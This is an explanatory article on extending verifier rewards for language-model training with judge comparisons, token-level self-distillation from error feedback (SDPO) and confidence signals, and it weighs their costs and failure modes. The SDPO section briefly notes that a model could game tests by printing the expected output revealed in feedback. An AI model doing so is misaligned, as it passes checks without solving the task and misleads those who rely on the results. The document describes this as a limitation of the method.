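Keeping the verifier's marks wherever they distinguish between attempts worked better than using the judge everywhere. Having the judge compare attempts added two or three points over having it score each one separately. The table gives only one result per method, so the difference between its last two rows means little. The best method also generated half as many attempts per step as the baseline, because it needed to replace fewer uniform groups.

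The judge has 685 billion parameters and is given the correct answer, so its verdicts add a good deal of outside knowledge. Some of the gain may therefore resemble distillation from a larger model. Using judges with 235 and 122 billion parameters also improved on the baseline.

One of the paper's examples shows how a comparison can go wrong. The task is to count the possible final scores on a ten-question quiz where the points for each question depend on whether the previous answer was right. The correct answer is 27. One attempt is a guess of 41 with almost no reasoning. The other works out the cases of one and two questions, concludes from them that the number of scores is always twice the number of questions, and reaches 20. The judge prefers the second because it shows some logic and because 20 is closer to 27.

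But the pattern is false, because four questions allow nine scores, not eight. A numerically closer answer isn't evidence of better reasoning either. The rescaling makes such mistakes more harmful because it stretches even a slight preference within the group to the full range from 0 to 1.

### Turning error messages into targets

A failed program often comes with an explanation, such as an error message or the test it failed, and pass/fail training throws this away. Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO) uses the explanation to teach the model at every token:

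1. The model makes an attempt, and the environment returns some text about it.
2. The trainer puts that text into the prompt and has the same model reread the attempt, without generating a new one. This gives its probabilities for each next token in the light of the feedback.
3. Training moves the model's ordinary probabilities, without the feedback, towards these.

Training pushes a token's probability up or down roughly in proportion to log(π′/π), where π is the probability the model gave the token before seeing the feedback and π′ is the probability it gave afterwards. Suppose a program crashes because it reads the first item of an empty list. The model had given a probability of 0.7 to reading the item immediately and 0.1 to first checking whether the list was empty. After the model sees the error message, these become 0.2 and 0.6. The logarithms are −1.25 and +1.79, so training discourages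 the first choice and encourages the second. Where the message barely changes a token's probability, the push is close to zero.

This approach addresses two weaknesses of pass/fail rewards. The feedback can carry far more than one bit, and credit goes to the specific tokens it concerns. Eight failed programs with different error messages would all be useful. The approach resembles STaR in teaching a model to do without a hint what it can do with one.

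The method relies on the model to interpret the feedback correctly. If the model misreads an error message, the trainer copies the misreading into the model's ordinary behaviour, and the verifier does not prevent this. Feedback can also reveal too much. If a failed test shows the expected output, the model may favour a program that simply prints it when rereading its attempt with that feedback. Where the environment returns only "wrong", as an answer matcher does, the trainer needs another source of explanation, such as a correct solution from the same group.

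### What each addition needs

| Addition | What it needs besides the verifier | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | Measurable parts of a solution, or a rubric and a judge | When the parts measure presentation |
| Step scores | Reference steps and a judge that recognises them | When the model never completes the last step |
| Confidence | A stated confidence with each answer | When the model states only a few round numbers |
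| Comparisons | A strong judge, and in *Reasoning Arena* the correct answer | When the judge prefers neat but false reasoning |
| Feedback in words | An environment that explains failures | When the model can't interpret the explanation |

Judges use the most time and compute. In the heart study, each run took about 26 hours on one GPU, most of it spent querying the judge about one criterion at a time. The study had to use an outside service to keep the delay manageable. The lower-compute version of *Reasoning Arena* averages 7.7 judge calls per group in training, and its reported reduction in attempts doesn't account for the hardware that runs the judge.

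Confidence training takes much less extra work, because its only label is the verifier's existing pass/fail mark. It is also the one addition here with a goal other than more correct answers, and it remains useful on problems the model will never learn to solve.
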